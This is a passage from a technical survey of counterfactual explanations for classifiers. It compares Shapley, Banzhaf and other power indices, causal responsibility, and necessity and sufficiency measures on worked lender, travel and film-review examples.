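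Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, ask whether the sign of a player's score matches what happens when that player alone leaves the full group. Here, a change would score above zero only if reverting it alone made the counterfactual invalid. They prove that the Shapley value meets this condition in strictly monotone games, where every added player raises the value. But the value of a game based on the predicted class is always 0 or 1, so it cannot rise with every added player if there are two or more changes. Lender B violates the condition, because each change scores 1/2 but reverting one alone has no effect.

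### A change that selects which other change counts

The ranking can fail if the case is not monotone. Suppose a lender looks at business profits for self-employed applicants and at salary for employees. The query is a self-employed applicant whose profits and salary are both too low. The counterfactual raises the salary (change 1), raises the profits (change 2) and switches the applicant to employee status (change 3). It is valid because the lender now looks at the higher salary.

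Here w(T) = 1 if T contains change 2 but not change 3, or if it contains both changes 1 and 3. Change 1 is necessary, because the lender rejects an employee with the old salary. Changes 2 and 3 are not necessary, because the lender still approves an employee with a high salary without change 2, and a self-employed applicant with high profits without change 3. Both are contributory, because reverting them together leads to rejection. The table shows what each change does in the six possible orders, where +1 means that it flips the decision to approval and −1 means that it flips it back to rejection.

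| Order | Effects |
|---|---|
| salary, profits, status | profits +1 |
| salary, status, profits | status +1 |
| profits, salary, status | profits +1 |
| profits, status, salary | profits +1, status −1, salary +1 |
| status, salary, profits | salary +1 |
| status, profits, salary | salary +1 |

Adding up the effects and dividing by six gives 1/2 for salary, 1/2 for profits and 0 for status. The necessary change gets the same value as one that is not necessary. The status change gets the same value as a spurious one, although it determines which of the two amounts the lender considers. It produces an approval in one order and undoes one in another, so its effects cancel in the average.

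Naudot and colleagues give an example in which this kind of cancellation leaves every player with a Shapley value of zero. That can't happen with a valid counterfactual, because the values must add up to w(C) = 1, but cancellation can still leave an individual change with a value of zero.

A slightly longer rule reverses the ranking. Suppose the lender looks at salary if the applicant is an employee and has a permanent contract, and at profits otherwise. The counterfactual now makes four changes: salary, profits, status and contract. Salary is again necessary and profits are not. But salary makes a difference only if it comes after both status and contract, which happens in a third of the orders. Profits make a difference unless they come after both, so they matter in two thirds of the orders. The Shapley values are 1/3 for salary, 2/3 for profits, and 0 for status and contract. With nine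 such conditions instead of two, the necessary change would score 1/10 and the unnecessary one 9/10.

### Three changes that cancel in pairs

When three switches control one stairwell light, flipping one or all three changes the light, and flipping two leaves it as it was. A classifier with this parity rule has w(T) = 1 if T contains one or three changes, and w(T) = 0 if T contains none or two.

In the counterfactual that makes all three changes, every change is necessary, because reverting any one of them leaves two and makes the counterfactual invalid. But each change is also sufficient alone, and the other two would then be superfluous. A change is "necessary" here only in the sense that it cannot be the single one reverted, and other valid counterfactuals built from these changes can omit it.

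Under parity, the Shapley values are 1/3 each, because in every order the first change flips the class, the second flips it back and the third flips it again. Lender A's rule, extended so that all three changes are needed, gives the same values. The scores therefore cannot be used to tell whether the counterfactual is maximally sparse, as it is under the extended rule, or whether a single change would be enough, as it is under parity.

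The depth-first search of Albini and colleagues misses the shorter answers too, because it stops at invalid sets and every pair is invalid.

### Other power indices on the six-feature rule

Game theorists have proposed many alternatives to the Shapley value for measuring a voter's power. Létoffé, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores*, adapt several of them to classifiers. They trace misleading SHAP scores to the use of the model's average output over the whole input space. They argue that a score should measure how often a feature is critical to a prediction, as voting indices do. The Shapley values in this section already count these cases, so the failures above come from averaging over combinations. Other indices average differently, and the six-feature rule shows the effect.

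The Banzhaf value gives every combination of the other changes the same weight:

βᵢ = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) Σ [ w(S ∪ {i}) − w(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. Leaving out the spurious change 5, there are eight such sets for each change. Change 1 makes a difference in five of them, change 2 in three, and changes 3 and 4 in one each. Rescaled to add up to 1, the values are 5/10, 3/10, 1/10 and 1/10.

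This is the same ranking as the Shapley value's, and the Banzhaf value does not reveal the roles either. Like the Shapley value, it is equal for a game and its dual, so it gives 1/2 to every change for both lender A and lender B. It does worse on the parity rule, where each change flips the class in two combinations and flips it back in two others, so all three necessary changes have a Banzhaf value of zero.

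Albini and colleagues include the Banzhaf value among the indices that match normalised CF-Freq when the counterfactuals are maximally sparse. This is true only of the rescaled Banzhaf value. If three changes are all needed, each makes a difference in only one of the four combinations of the other two, so its unscaled value is 1/4 instead of 1/3.

Two other indices use only the smallest sets, those that stop working if they lose any member. The Deegan–Packel index gives each smallest set an equal share of the credit and divides that share equally among the set's members. The Holler–Packel index counts how many of the smallest sets a change belongs to. For the six-feature rule, the calculation can start from the smallest sufficient sets of changes, {1, 2} and {1, 3, 4}, or from the smallest sets of reversions that make the counterfactual invalid, {1}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}. Each row of the table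 adds up to 1.

| Index | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 7/12 | 3/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Banzhaf, rescaled | 5/10 | 3/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| Deegan–Packel, sufficient sets | 5/12 | 3/12 | 2/12 | 2/12 |
| Deegan–Packel, reversions | 4/12 | 4/12 | 2/12 | 2/12 |
| Holler–Packel, sufficient sets | 2/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Holler–Packel, reversions | 1/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

Change 5 scores 0 in every row. As Létoffé and colleagues note, the same features appear in both kinds of list. But the ranking depends on which list is used. With reversions, the Deegan–Packel index ties the necessary change 1 with the contributory change 2, and the Holler–Packel index ranks change 2 first. Change 2 appears in more of the sets because it must be paired with one of two other changes, which gives two sets, whereas change 1 forms a set by itself.

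Both versions are in use. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) computes these indices from the smallest sets of features that guarantee the original prediction. For the six-feature query, those are the reversion sets, so the paper's Holler–Packel index would rank feature 2 first. The voting game of Albini and colleagues has the same smallest sets, because its winning sets are those that preserve the query's prediction.

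In a monotone case, the unrescaled Holler–Packel count on sufficient sets does identify the roles. Dividing by the number of smallest sets gives 2/2 for change 1, 1/2 for changes 2, 3 and 4, and 0/2 for change 5. A value of 1 marks a necessary change. These values are the CF-Freq scores for a set of counterfactuals that contains each maximally sparse version of x′ exactly once. Counting changes can therefore identify the roles, but only with a complete list of these versions, which ordinary generators do not supply. If the scores are rescaled to add up to 1, change 1 gets 2/5, which no longer shows that it is necessary.

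The method also depends on monotonicity. For the lender that chooses between salary and profits, the smallest sufficient sets are {profits} and {salary, status}. Each change, including the necessary one, is in only one of these two sets.

### Responsibility

A score from the theory of causation comes closest to expressing the roles directly. Chockler and Halpern observe in *Responsibility and Blame* that a voter seems less responsible for an 11–0 victory than for a 6–5 one. They define a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. In the 6–5 vote, each voter on the winning side is decisive and has a responsibility of 1. In the 11–0 vote, five others would have to switch sides first, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. Something that is not a cause has a responsibility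 of 0.

For a counterfactual, k is the smallest number of other changes that can be reverted with the counterfactual still valid, such that reverting change i as well makes it invalid. In the six-feature example:

- Change 1 needs no other reversion, so k = 0 and its responsibility is 1.
- Change 2 matters once change 3 or 4 is reverted, so k = 1 and its responsibility is 1/2.
- Changes 3 and 4 each matter once change 2 is reverted, which also gives 1/2.
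- Change 5 never matters, so its responsibility is 0.

A responsibility of 1 always means that the change is necessary, because necessity is defined as k = 0. A value between 0 and 1 always means that the change is contributory, and in a monotone case 0 always means that it is spurious. If a change i is contributory, some set T is sufficient with i and insufficient without it. Reverting everything outside T and i leaves the counterfactual valid, and reverting i as well makes it invalid, so k is finite and the responsibility is above 0.

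The score therefore distinguishes lender A, whose two changes each have a responsibility of 1, from lender B, whose two changes each have a responsibility of 1/2. Chockler and Halpern discuss a case like lender B's in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and either rock would break it. In a simple model, Suzy's throw has a responsibility of 1/2. If the model also includes the fact that Suzy's rock arrives first, Billy's throw is no longer a cause. The simple model is appropriate for a classifier that receives all its inputs at once, because no input arrives first.

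The score also works for some rules that are not monotone. For the lender that chooses between salary and profits, salary has a responsibility of 1, and profits and status have 1/2 each. Under parity, all three changes have a responsibility of 1.

*Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (Bertossi, Li and colleagues, 2020) turns responsibility into a score for classifier inputs, called RESP. In its example, a bank denies a loan to Alice, who is 30. Removing her recent credit inquiries would not change the decision, but it would if she were also five years older. Removing the inquiries therefore has to be combined with one other change to affect the decision. RESP also averages over the values a feature takes in the population, so a rare value that would reverse the decision counts for little.

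These additions affect what the score shows about roles. *Attribution-Scores and Causal Counterfactuals as Explanations in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points out that with the generalised score, two feature values can have different scores even when changing either one alone can flip the label. The values 1 and 1/2 identify the roles only if x and x′ are fixed and there is no averaging.

The starting point also matters, because RESP starts from the query, whereas the roles depend on reversions from the counterfactual. If we start from the six-feature query and change features to their values in x′, features 1 and 2 each need one other change before they matter, and features 3 and 4 each need two. Their RESP scores are 1/2, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/3, so change 1, which is necessary, again ties with change 2.

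Even from the right starting point, responsibility misses one kind of contributory change. Suppose a lender approves if income is high and the loan is either small or backed by a guarantor. The query has a low income, a small loan and no guarantor, and the counterfactual has a higher income, a larger loan and a guarantor. Income and the guarantor are necessary. The larger loan only makes approval harder, and is the reason the guarantor is needed. Reverting the guarantor leads to rejection, and reverting the loan as well restores the approval, so the loan change is contributory. But its responsibility is 0, because k counts only reversions that leave the counterfactual valid, and reverting the loan never turns an approval into a rejection.

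Here the Shapley values are more informative. They are 5/6 for income, 1/3 for the guarantor and −1/6 for the larger loan. The negative score distinguishes the loan change from a spurious one here, although Bertossi and colleagues mention negative scores as a sign that SHAP lacks a causal meaning.

Responsibility is also coarse. It gives changes 2, 3 and 4 of the six-feature rule the same score, although change 2 can combine with either 3 or 4. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) makes this criticism with a similar example, in which one player belongs to both of the smallest responsible groups and gets no more credit than players who belong to only one.

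Such ties are common in real data. *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens* (2021) lists several indices for one person in the Adult-Income dataset, a married 35-year-old who works in sales. Seven of the eight features with non-zero scores have a responsibility of 0.5, but their Shapley–Shubik values range from 0.059 for relationship to 0.226 for education.

Biradar and colleagues found the same tendency in a test on records of criminal defendants. The classifier used race for ordinary inputs and two irrelevant features for unusual ones, a design meant to deceive the attribution method LIME. LIME never placed race among the top three features. Responsibility ranked race first for 92% of the defendants, but it also ranked each irrelevant feature first, often in a tie, for 60%. The Holler–Packel index ranked race first for 85% and each irrelevant feature first for only 16%. Responsibility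 is useful for telling roles apart but much less useful for ranking features with the same role.

### Testing the roles directly

Reversions define the roles, so one can also test for them without computing a score. Reverting each change alone takes |C| model queries and finds all the necessary changes, whether or not the case is monotone. The result of this test, which Naudot and colleagues call the counterfactual index, is one term of the Shapley sum, with a weight of 1/|C|. Bertossi and colleagues prove this for the corresponding term in SHAP. For change 1 in the six-feature example, this term is 1/5 and the total is 7/12. The rest comes from other combinations, so one can't tell from the total whether the change is necessary.

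Separating contributory changes from spurious ones can take up to 2^|C| queries, one for each combination of changes. If the model's rule is unknown, calculating exact Shapley values requires the results of all these queries, so it takes no fewer queries than reading the roles directly from the results.

Many contributory changes turn up much sooner. If reverting two changes together makes the counterfactual invalid but reverting either one alone does not, both are contributory. With 20 changes, testing every single change and every pair takes 210 queries, and adding every set of three brings the total to 1,350. If a change has made no difference in any of these tests, its responsibility is at most 1/4, but it is not necessarily spurious.

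Monotonicity reduces the testing needed when many changes are necessary. A combination that lacks any necessary change fails, so only the combinations that include all of them need testing. If 8 of 12 changes are necessary, testing the 12 single reversions and the 16 combinations of the other four is enough to determine every role, instead of testing all 4,096 combinations.

If no change is necessary, identifying a spurious change can take many tests, even in a monotone case. Suppose that any 10 of 19 changes are sufficient, and the question is whether a twentieth change is spurious. It might complete a sufficient set with only one particular group of nine others. There are 92,378 groups of nine, and the result for one does not determine the result for any other, so showing that the twentieth change is spurious requires testing all of them.

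## A travel classifier whose features take several values

In the six-feature rule, every feature was either 0 or 1, so it could change in only one way. Many real features have more than two values, and the outcome then depends on which new value the counterfactual uses. Amgoud and Cooper illustrate their theory of counterfactual explanations with such a classifier, for deciding where to take a friend based on the temperature and the friend's favourite activity.

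| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | beach | beach | beach |
| Mild | mountain | cinema | cinema |
| Freezing | cinema | cinema | mountain |

Suppose the query is freezing and reading, for which the classifier chooses the cinema. Changing the temperature to hot flips the decision, but changing it to mild does not. Changing the activity to skiing also flips the decision, but changing it to climbing does not. Changing both features gives four possible new inputs, and reverting the changes shows that the features play different roles in each.

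| New input | Decision | Temperature change | Activity change |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot, climbing | beach | necessary | spurious |
| mild, climbing | mountain | necessary | necessary |
| hot, skiing | beach | contributory | contributory |
| mild, skiing | cinema | not a valid counterfactual | not a valid counterfactual |

If each feature had only two values, this table would have only one row. The change from reading to climbing is spurious if the temperature becomes hot, because the classifier then chooses the beach whatever the activity. The same change is necessary if the temperature becomes mild, because the classifier then chooses the mountain only for a climber. In the last row, changing the activity to skiing would change the decision on its own, but it doesn't when the temperature also becomes milder.

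In the first row, the Shapley values for the predicted class are 1 for temperature and 0 for activity. In both the second and third rows they are 1/2 each, even though the features' roles differ between those rows, just as lenders A and B tied despite their different roles. Averaging over counterfactuals hides more of these differences. The query has five valid counterfactuals, the three in the table and two that change a single feature. If a generator returns each of them once, BIN-CF-SHAP gives temperature 3/5 and activity 2/5, and CF-Freq gives both 4/5. Neither score shows that the activity change is necessary in two of the five counterfactuals, contributory in one, spurious in one and absent from one.

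For the mild-and-climbing query, the classifier chooses the mountain. Any single change flips the decision, so each is necessary when it is the only change. If both features change, three of the four new inputs are valid counterfactuals, and both changes are contributory in all three because either one alone would flip the decision. For the fourth, freezing and skiing, the classifier chooses the mountain again. The change to freezing is therefore necessary by itself and contributory when combined with reading, but it gives no counterfactual when combined with skiing.

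With three classes, the features' roles also depend on which new decisions count. Changing mild to hot and climbing to reading makes the classifier choose the beach instead of the mountain. Reverting the temperature leads to the cinema, which is still not the mountain, so the temperature change is contributory. But if the friend wants to go to the beach, the cinema doesn't count. Temperature is then necessary and activity is spurious. Ignatiev and colleagues define both versions and call an explanation "targeted" if it has to reach a particular class. The roles in this section are for the untargeted version.

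### Two forms and five types of explanation

Amgoud and Cooper divide counterfactual explanations into two forms. A necessary reason is a set of present values whose absence changes the decision, and a sufficient reason is a set whose presence changes it. Either form can be global, concerning a whole class, or local, concerning one query. Local sufficient reasons are "sceptical" if they guarantee a different decision whatever the other features are, and "credulous" if they need to change the decision only when the other features keep their query values.

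| Type | Condition on the set of values | Mild and climbing | Freezing and reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary | every input that lacks any of them gets a different decision | none | none |
| Local necessary | the query has them, and changing exactly these always changes the decision | {mild}, {climbing} | none |
| Global sufficient | every input that has them all gets a different decision | {hot}, {reading} and seven complete inputs | {hot} and five complete inputs |
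| Sceptical sufficient | as above, and the query has none of them | {hot}, {reading} and three pairs | {hot} and three pairs |
| Credulous sufficient | the query has none of them, and inserting them changes its decision | {hot}, {freezing}, {reading}, {skiing} and three pairs | {hot}, {skiing} and three pairs |

Neither query has a global necessary reason, but the beach class has one, {hot}, because the classifier never outputs "beach" for a mild or freezing day.

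The five types follow from nine axioms, conditions that an explanation method might satisfy. For example, Success requires at least one explanation for every query. Feasibility requires an explanation to consist of the query's own values, and Sceptical Validity requires every way of changing exactly those values to flip the decision. Amgoud and Cooper prove that the methods satisfying both Feasibility and Sceptical Validity are exactly those that return only local necessary reasons. They also prove that no method can satisfy all three axioms, so some queries have no local necessary reason.

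The freezing-and-reading query is one of them. The classifier's output is still the cinema if the temperature becomes mild, if the activity becomes climbing, or if the temperature becomes mild and the activity becomes skiing. This can happen only because some features have more than two values. When every feature has two values, the old values that a valid counterfactual replaces always form a local necessary reason, because each has only one other value to change to.

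Sceptical sufficient reasons may also fail to exist, even with two-valued features. This happens, for example, if only one input gets a different decision and that input shares a value with the query. Global and credulous sufficient reasons always exist if the classifier can reach more than one decision.

Almost all existing generators return credulous sufficient reasons, the weakest type. Amgoud and Cooper prove this for methods that minimise the number of changes or a distance, and for methods that accept any counterfactual within a set distance. A credulous reason is only guaranteed to produce the new decision for one input. Both {hot} and {skiing} are credulous reasons for the freezing-and-reading query. Hot always leads to the beach, but skiing leads to the mountain only if it is still freezing.

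Ignatiev and colleagues add this information to the explanation. Their method has two steps:

1. It goes through the features and asks a solver whether the decision can still change if that feature keeps its query value. If so, the feature stays as it is. Starting with temperature, the solver finds that skiing flips the decision on a freezing day, so only the activity has to change.
2. It looks for unchanged features that can take any value without affecting the new decision. The rest form the "support" and must keep their values. Temperature belongs to the support here, because skiing on a mild day leads to the cinema.

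If the method starts with activity instead, it returns the change to hot with no support, because a hot day leads to the beach for every activity.

### Where the reasons match the reversion test

The test for a necessary reason starts from the query, whereas the test for a necessary change starts from the counterfactual. The mild-and-climbing and freezing-and-reading inputs show that neither implies the other:

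- If mild and climbing is the query, both of its values are local necessary reasons. But both changes are contributory in the freezing-and-reading counterfactual.
- If freezing and reading is the query, it has no necessary reason. But both changes are necessary in the mild-and-climbing counterfactual.

If a necessary reason consists of a single value, any new value for that feature flips the decision by itself, so a change to the feature is never spurious. A change to one feature can be spurious when the reason has several values. For the hot-and-climbing query, {hot, climbing} is a local necessary reason because the classifier never chooses the beach if both values change. But the activity change is spurious in every counterfactual that includes it, since temperature alone determines whether the classifier chooses the beach.

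A set of changes is sufficient exactly when its new values form a credulous sufficient reason.

If a counterfactual contains a sceptical or global sufficient reason, no change outside that reason is necessary, because reverting it leaves the guarantee intact. For each counterfactual they tested, Ignatiev and colleagues computed a minimal set of its values that guarantees the new class. Any changes outside this set were therefore not necessary. The set left out at least one changed feature in 22.6% of DiCE's counterfactuals for tree ensembles and 9.2% of those for small neural networks. For an implementation of Wachter and colleagues' method, the figures were 99.2% and 82.6% respectively. These are minimum figures, because a different minimal set might have left out a changed feature in other cases. They also don't show whether the omitted changes were contributory or spurious.

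Ji and Darwiche (2023), in *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features*, use "necessary" in another sense. Their "necessary reason" is a minimal set of the query's feature values such that some change to them flips the decision. In their example, a classifier judges Susan, who is at least 55, overweight and has blood type A, to be susceptible to a disease. Her weight and blood type together form a necessary reason, because changing them to normal weight and type AB flips the decision, although changing them to underweight and type B does not. Amgoud and Cooper object that such a reason is useless to a person because it guarantees that some change will work but doesn't specify which one.

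Ji and Darwiche address this by letting a reason contain several values of the same feature. Susan's reason becomes "overweight, or blood type A, B or AB". Only two combinations violate it, type O with normal weight and type O with underweight, and both flip the decision. According to *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023), every violation of such a "general necessary reason" flips the decision. The freezing-and-reading query has no local necessary reason, but "freezing or mild" is a general necessary reason for it, and only changing the temperature to hot violates it.

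*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) calls a value necessary if it belongs to every minimal set of values that guarantees the decision. If features have two values, changing one necessary value always flips the decision, but changing two might not. The same happens in the mild-and-climbing query, where changing both values to freezing and skiing still gives the mountain. If features have three values, even changing one necessary value can leave the decision the same. In the other query, only freezing and reading together guarantee the cinema, so both values are necessary by this definition, yet changing freezing to mild still gives the cinema.

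### Minimal sets and smallest sets

Amgoud and Cooper distinguish two kinds of sparse explanation. A set of changes is subset-minimal if no proper subset of its features could flip the decision, whatever new values those features took. It is smallest if no set with fewer changes flips the decision. Every smallest set is subset-minimal, but some subset-minimal sets, such as {1, 3, 4} in the six-feature rule, are not smallest.

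When features can take more than two values, a maximally sparse counterfactual might not even be subset-minimal, because a different new value for one of the changed features might have been enough. For the freezing-and-reading query, the mild-and-climbing counterfactual is maximally sparse, because reverting either or both changes brings back the cinema. It is not subset-minimal, because changing only the temperature to hot also flips the decision. The reversion test cannot detect this, since it only tries values from the query and the counterfactual.

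In the travel example, the subset-minimal sets are also the smallest, because every query has a valid counterfactual with one change. For the query mild and climbing, they are {hot}, {freezing}, {reading} and {skiing}. For the query freezing and reading, they are {hot} and {skiing}. The paper's lists omit {freezing} and {skiing} for the first query and {skiing} for the second, although these sets meet its definition.

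### Checking an explanation and finding one

Amgoud and Cooper also study how hard it is to check whether a given set of values is an explanation of a particular type, and to find one. They assume the classifier is a known Boolean formula with n two-valued features. "Linear" in the table means the time grows in proportion to n.

| Type | Checking | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Credulous sufficient | linear | NP-hard |
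| Local necessary | linear | NP-hard |
| Sceptical sufficient | co-NP-complete | linear |
| Global necessary | co-NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Global sufficient | co-NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Smallest set or nearest counterfactual | co-NP-complete | NP-hard |

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution is quick to verify, even if finding one may be slow. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) notes that an efficient algorithm for any NP-hard problem is unlikely, because it would imply that P = NP. For problems in co-NP, a single counterexample quickly proves that the answer is no, but confirming a yes may require ruling out an enormous number of counterexamples. The co-NP-complete problems are the hardest problems in co-NP.

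Checking a credulous sufficient reason takes one run of the classifier with the new values inserted. Finding one is NP-hard because it requires finding an input with a different decision, which can be as hard as finding values that make an arbitrary formula true. Finding a sceptical sufficient reason is easier. If one exists, the input with every feature switched contains it, so that input is also a sceptical reason. One run on that input therefore finds a sceptical reason or shows that none exists, but the resulting explanation changes every feature. Checking a smaller candidate is harder because it requires considering all possible values of the remaining features.

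Two of these results change if features have more than two values. Finding a sceptical sufficient reason becomes NP-hard, and checking a local necessary reason becomes co-NP-complete. When features have two values, a set of features can all change in only one way, so the check takes only one run. Ten features with three values each can all change in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, and the check requires every one of these changes to flip the decision.

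Amgoud and Cooper also list the check for subset-minimal sets as linear, but this appears to be a mistake. Their proof covers only the check that the set flips the decision, not the check that no proper subset does. Their construction for smallest sets suggests that the full check is co-NP-hard. In that construction, every feature of the query is 0 and the candidate explanation changes them all to 1, so any other set that flips the decision is a proper subset of the candidate. Checking that the candidate is subset-minimal is therefore as hard as checking that it is smallest.

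The number of values a feature can take doesn't affect the reversion test on a given counterfactual, because the test uses only the old and new values of each changed feature. Finding the necessary changes still takes one run per change. The hard checks involve many inputs. They include checking whether every other new value would also work, whether a smaller set of changes exists and whether a change is spurious.

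These results describe the worst case, but finding an explanation is often practical. Vidal and Ferry report that solvers for one common class of optimisation problems have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly because of better hardware. Ignatiev and colleagues found a subset-minimal set and its support for each of the 3,755 predictions they tested on 21 datasets. This took about two seconds on average for tree ensembles and 0.3 seconds for neural networks, although the networks had only two hidden layers, with 16 and 8 neurons. Listing every counterfactual with the fewest possible changes, which they tried only for the tree ensembles, was much slower and reached the five-minute limit in 428 cases.

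## Income, credit and health models tested one feature at a time

The classifiers so far had rules short enough to read, but a trained model with 20 or 200 features does not, so researchers probe it by searching for counterfactuals under restrictions, such as letting only one feature change. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Tan and two co-authors, 2021) defined two measures of this kind and also introduced the frequency score CF-Freq. Both measures are still in use.

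### One feature free, or one feature fixed

In the paper's terms, a value is necessary if changing it alone flips the prediction and sufficient if keeping it preserves the prediction. To measure how far each holds, Mothilal and Tan run a generator on N queries, request nCF counterfactuals for each, and count the distinct valid ones it finds:

necessity of feature j = (number found when only j may change) / (nCF × N)

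sufficiency of feature j = (number found when all features may change − number found when j is held fixed) / (nCF × N)

The sufficiency formula subtracts because a generator sometimes fails even when every feature is free.

The paper illustrates the measures with a classifier that returns class 1 if 0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ is at least 0.5. All three features equal 1 in the query, so the sum is 0.6. Setting x₁ to 0 lowers the sum to 0.2 and flips the class. Setting only x₂ or only x₃ to 0 leaves 0.5, which is still enough, but setting both to 0 leaves 0.4 and flips the class. No single value is sufficient to keep the prediction, since even x₁ alone contributes only 0.4.

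If the features can only be 0 or 1, the query has five valid counterfactuals. A search that finds every counterfactual there is would give these scores:

| Measure | Requested | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Necessity | 5 | 1/5 | 0 | 0 |
| Sufficiency | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sufficiency | 5 | 4/5 | 3/5 | 3/5 |

The scores mean little unless the reader knows how many counterfactuals were requested. When that number rises from one to five, the necessity of x₁ drops from 1 to 1/5, although the model is unchanged, because changing x₁ alone produces only one distinct counterfactual. Its sufficiency rises from 0 to 4/5 because only one counterfactual remains when x₁ is fixed, which is enough for a request for one but not for five.

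Both measures start from the query and look for new counterfactuals, so they rate a feature in general and do not assign roles. Here are the roles in all five counterfactuals:

| Features changed | Change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | necessary | – | – |
| 1 and 2 | necessary | spurious | – |
| 1 and 3 | necessary | – | spurious |
| 2 and 3 | – | necessary | necessary |
| 1, 2 and 3 | contributory | contributory | contributory |

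Feature 2 has a necessity of 0 but appears in every role somewhere in the table. Feature 1 has the highest possible necessity when one counterfactual is requested, but changing it is only contributory in the last row, because changing features 2 and 3 would flip the class without it.

If no valid counterfactual exists with feature j held fixed, then changing j is necessary in every counterfactual. Reverting j would restore its old value, and no input with that value is a valid counterfactual. A maximum score on the measure called sufficiency therefore identifies a necessary change, the same reversal as with income in the loan example.

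### Testing the features that LIME and SHAP rank highest

Mothilal and Tan used the measures to check two attribution methods. SHAP used the median of each feature as its background. LIME fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs near the query and uses the coefficients as scores. The classifiers came from three datasets:

- Adult-Income has eight features from 1994 US census records, and the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000.
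- LendingClub has eight features of peer-to-peer loans from 2007 to 2011, and the model predicts repayment.
- German-Credit has 20 features of borrowers, and the model predicts good or bad credit risk.

For 200 test inputs from each dataset, DiCE was asked for between one and eight counterfactuals that changed only the feature ranked first, second or third. That feature was then held fixed while DiCE could change the others.

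In German-Credit, changing a top-three feature alone never produced more than 50% of the requested counterfactuals, and often produced less than 20%. Changing the features outside the top three produced almost 100%. As Mothilal and Tan partly acknowledge, this comparison is uneven because it compares one feature with 17 that can all change together. Adult-Income showed the same pattern less strongly.

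The dominant feature in the LendingClub data is the loan grade, which the company assigns as an indicator of repayment. LIME ranked it first for 98% of the inputs and SHAP for 73%. When only one counterfactual was requested, changing LIME's top feature was enough for almost every input. The success rate fell as more were requested, and at eight the features outside the top three had a higher success rate. Some of that fall occurs because the grade has only seven levels, so changing it alone can yield at most six distinct counterfactuals, or 75% of a request for eight. Changing a yes-or-no feature alone could yield only one of the eight.

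The sufficiency results don't have this problem. In Adult-Income and German-Credit, DiCE still found nearly all the counterfactuals requested when the top feature, or even all of the top three, was kept fixed, so sufficiency was close to zero. For the loan grade, it was below 20%. Nearly every input therefore has a valid counterfactual that leaves the top-ranked feature unchanged, so not every counterfactual needs to change that feature. The change may still be necessary in each counterfactual that includes it.

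The paper repeats the tests on a neural network that predicts whether an emergency patient will be admitted to hospital. The network uses 222 features and has two hidden layers, of 300 and 100 neurons. Changing LIME's third-ranked feature produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing its first or second. The reason was the Emergency Severity Index, a nurse's rating of how urgent the case is, which LIME ranked third for about 26% of the patients. With any of the top three features held fixed, DiCE found 100% of the counterfactuals when asked for one and 68% when asked for eight, the same as with every feature free.

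All these tests assume that each feature can vary independently of the others. Watson and colleagues criticise this as a strong assumption. If a loan grade partly reflects a credit score, an input with a better grade but an unchanged score may not describe any real borrower.

### Graded scores for sets of features

The measures of Watson and colleagues apply to sets of features as well as single ones. A factor c is a condition such as "these features keep their original values". For an outcome y,

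sufficiency = P(y occurs, given that c holds)

necessity = P(c holds, given that y occurs).

They compare these probabilities to the precision and recall of a classifier that predicts y whenever c holds. The probabilities depend on the "context", the collection of inputs counted. In the loan example, the context was the 16 combinations of changes.

One of their examples is a film review reduced to four words, "read book forget movie", which a neural network wrongly classed as positive. They replaced words with "plate", because the network classed the usual placeholder for an unknown word as positive too. After trying every combination, they report that keeping "read", "forget" and "movie" is sufficient for a positive prediction, and that replacing any one of these three makes it negative. So only two of the 16 versions are positive, the original and the one that replaces just "book". If each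 version counts once, the scores for the positive prediction are:

| Words kept | Sufficiency | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| read, forget and movie | 1 | 1 |
| read and movie | 1/2 | 1 |
| read | 1/4 | 1 |
| book | 1/8 | 1/2 |

Anchors, an older method that looks for conditions sufficient for a prediction, returned a pair of words with a precision of 0.94. But no pair guarantees a positive prediction in the 16 versions above. The results differ because Anchors uses random replacements instead of "plate".

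A high sufficiency can also be uninformative. Replacing "book" has a sufficiency of 7/8 for the negative prediction, but the same proportion of all versions, 14 of 16, is negative.

The necessity score turns out to be more useful for finding roles than the Shapley value is. Take a single counterfactual and count every combination of its changes once. In a monotone case, the necessity of a change for the new prediction is 1 if the change is necessary, between 1/2 and 1 if it is contributory, and exactly 1/2 if it is spurious. To see why, pair each combination that lacks the change with the one that adds it:

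1. If the change is spurious, both members of each pair are sufficient or neither is, so half of the sufficient combinations include the change.
2. If it is contributory, in at least one pair only the combination with the change is sufficient. Monotonicity rules out the reverse, so the share is above 1/2. It is below 1 because reverting the change alone leaves a sufficient combination.
3. If it is necessary, no combination without it is sufficient, so the share is 1.

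The loan scores of 6/6, 4/6, 4/6 and 3/6 fit this rule. So do the scores for the counterfactual that replaces all four words of the review: 8/14 each for "read", "forget" and "movie", and 7/14 for "book". Lender A's two changes score 1 each and lender B's score 2/3 each, although the Shapley values are the same for both lenders. Parity breaks the rule because it isn't monotone. Each of its three necessary changes scores 2/4, the same as a spurious change. Even in monotone cases, the method requires running the model on all 2ⁿ combinations of n changes.

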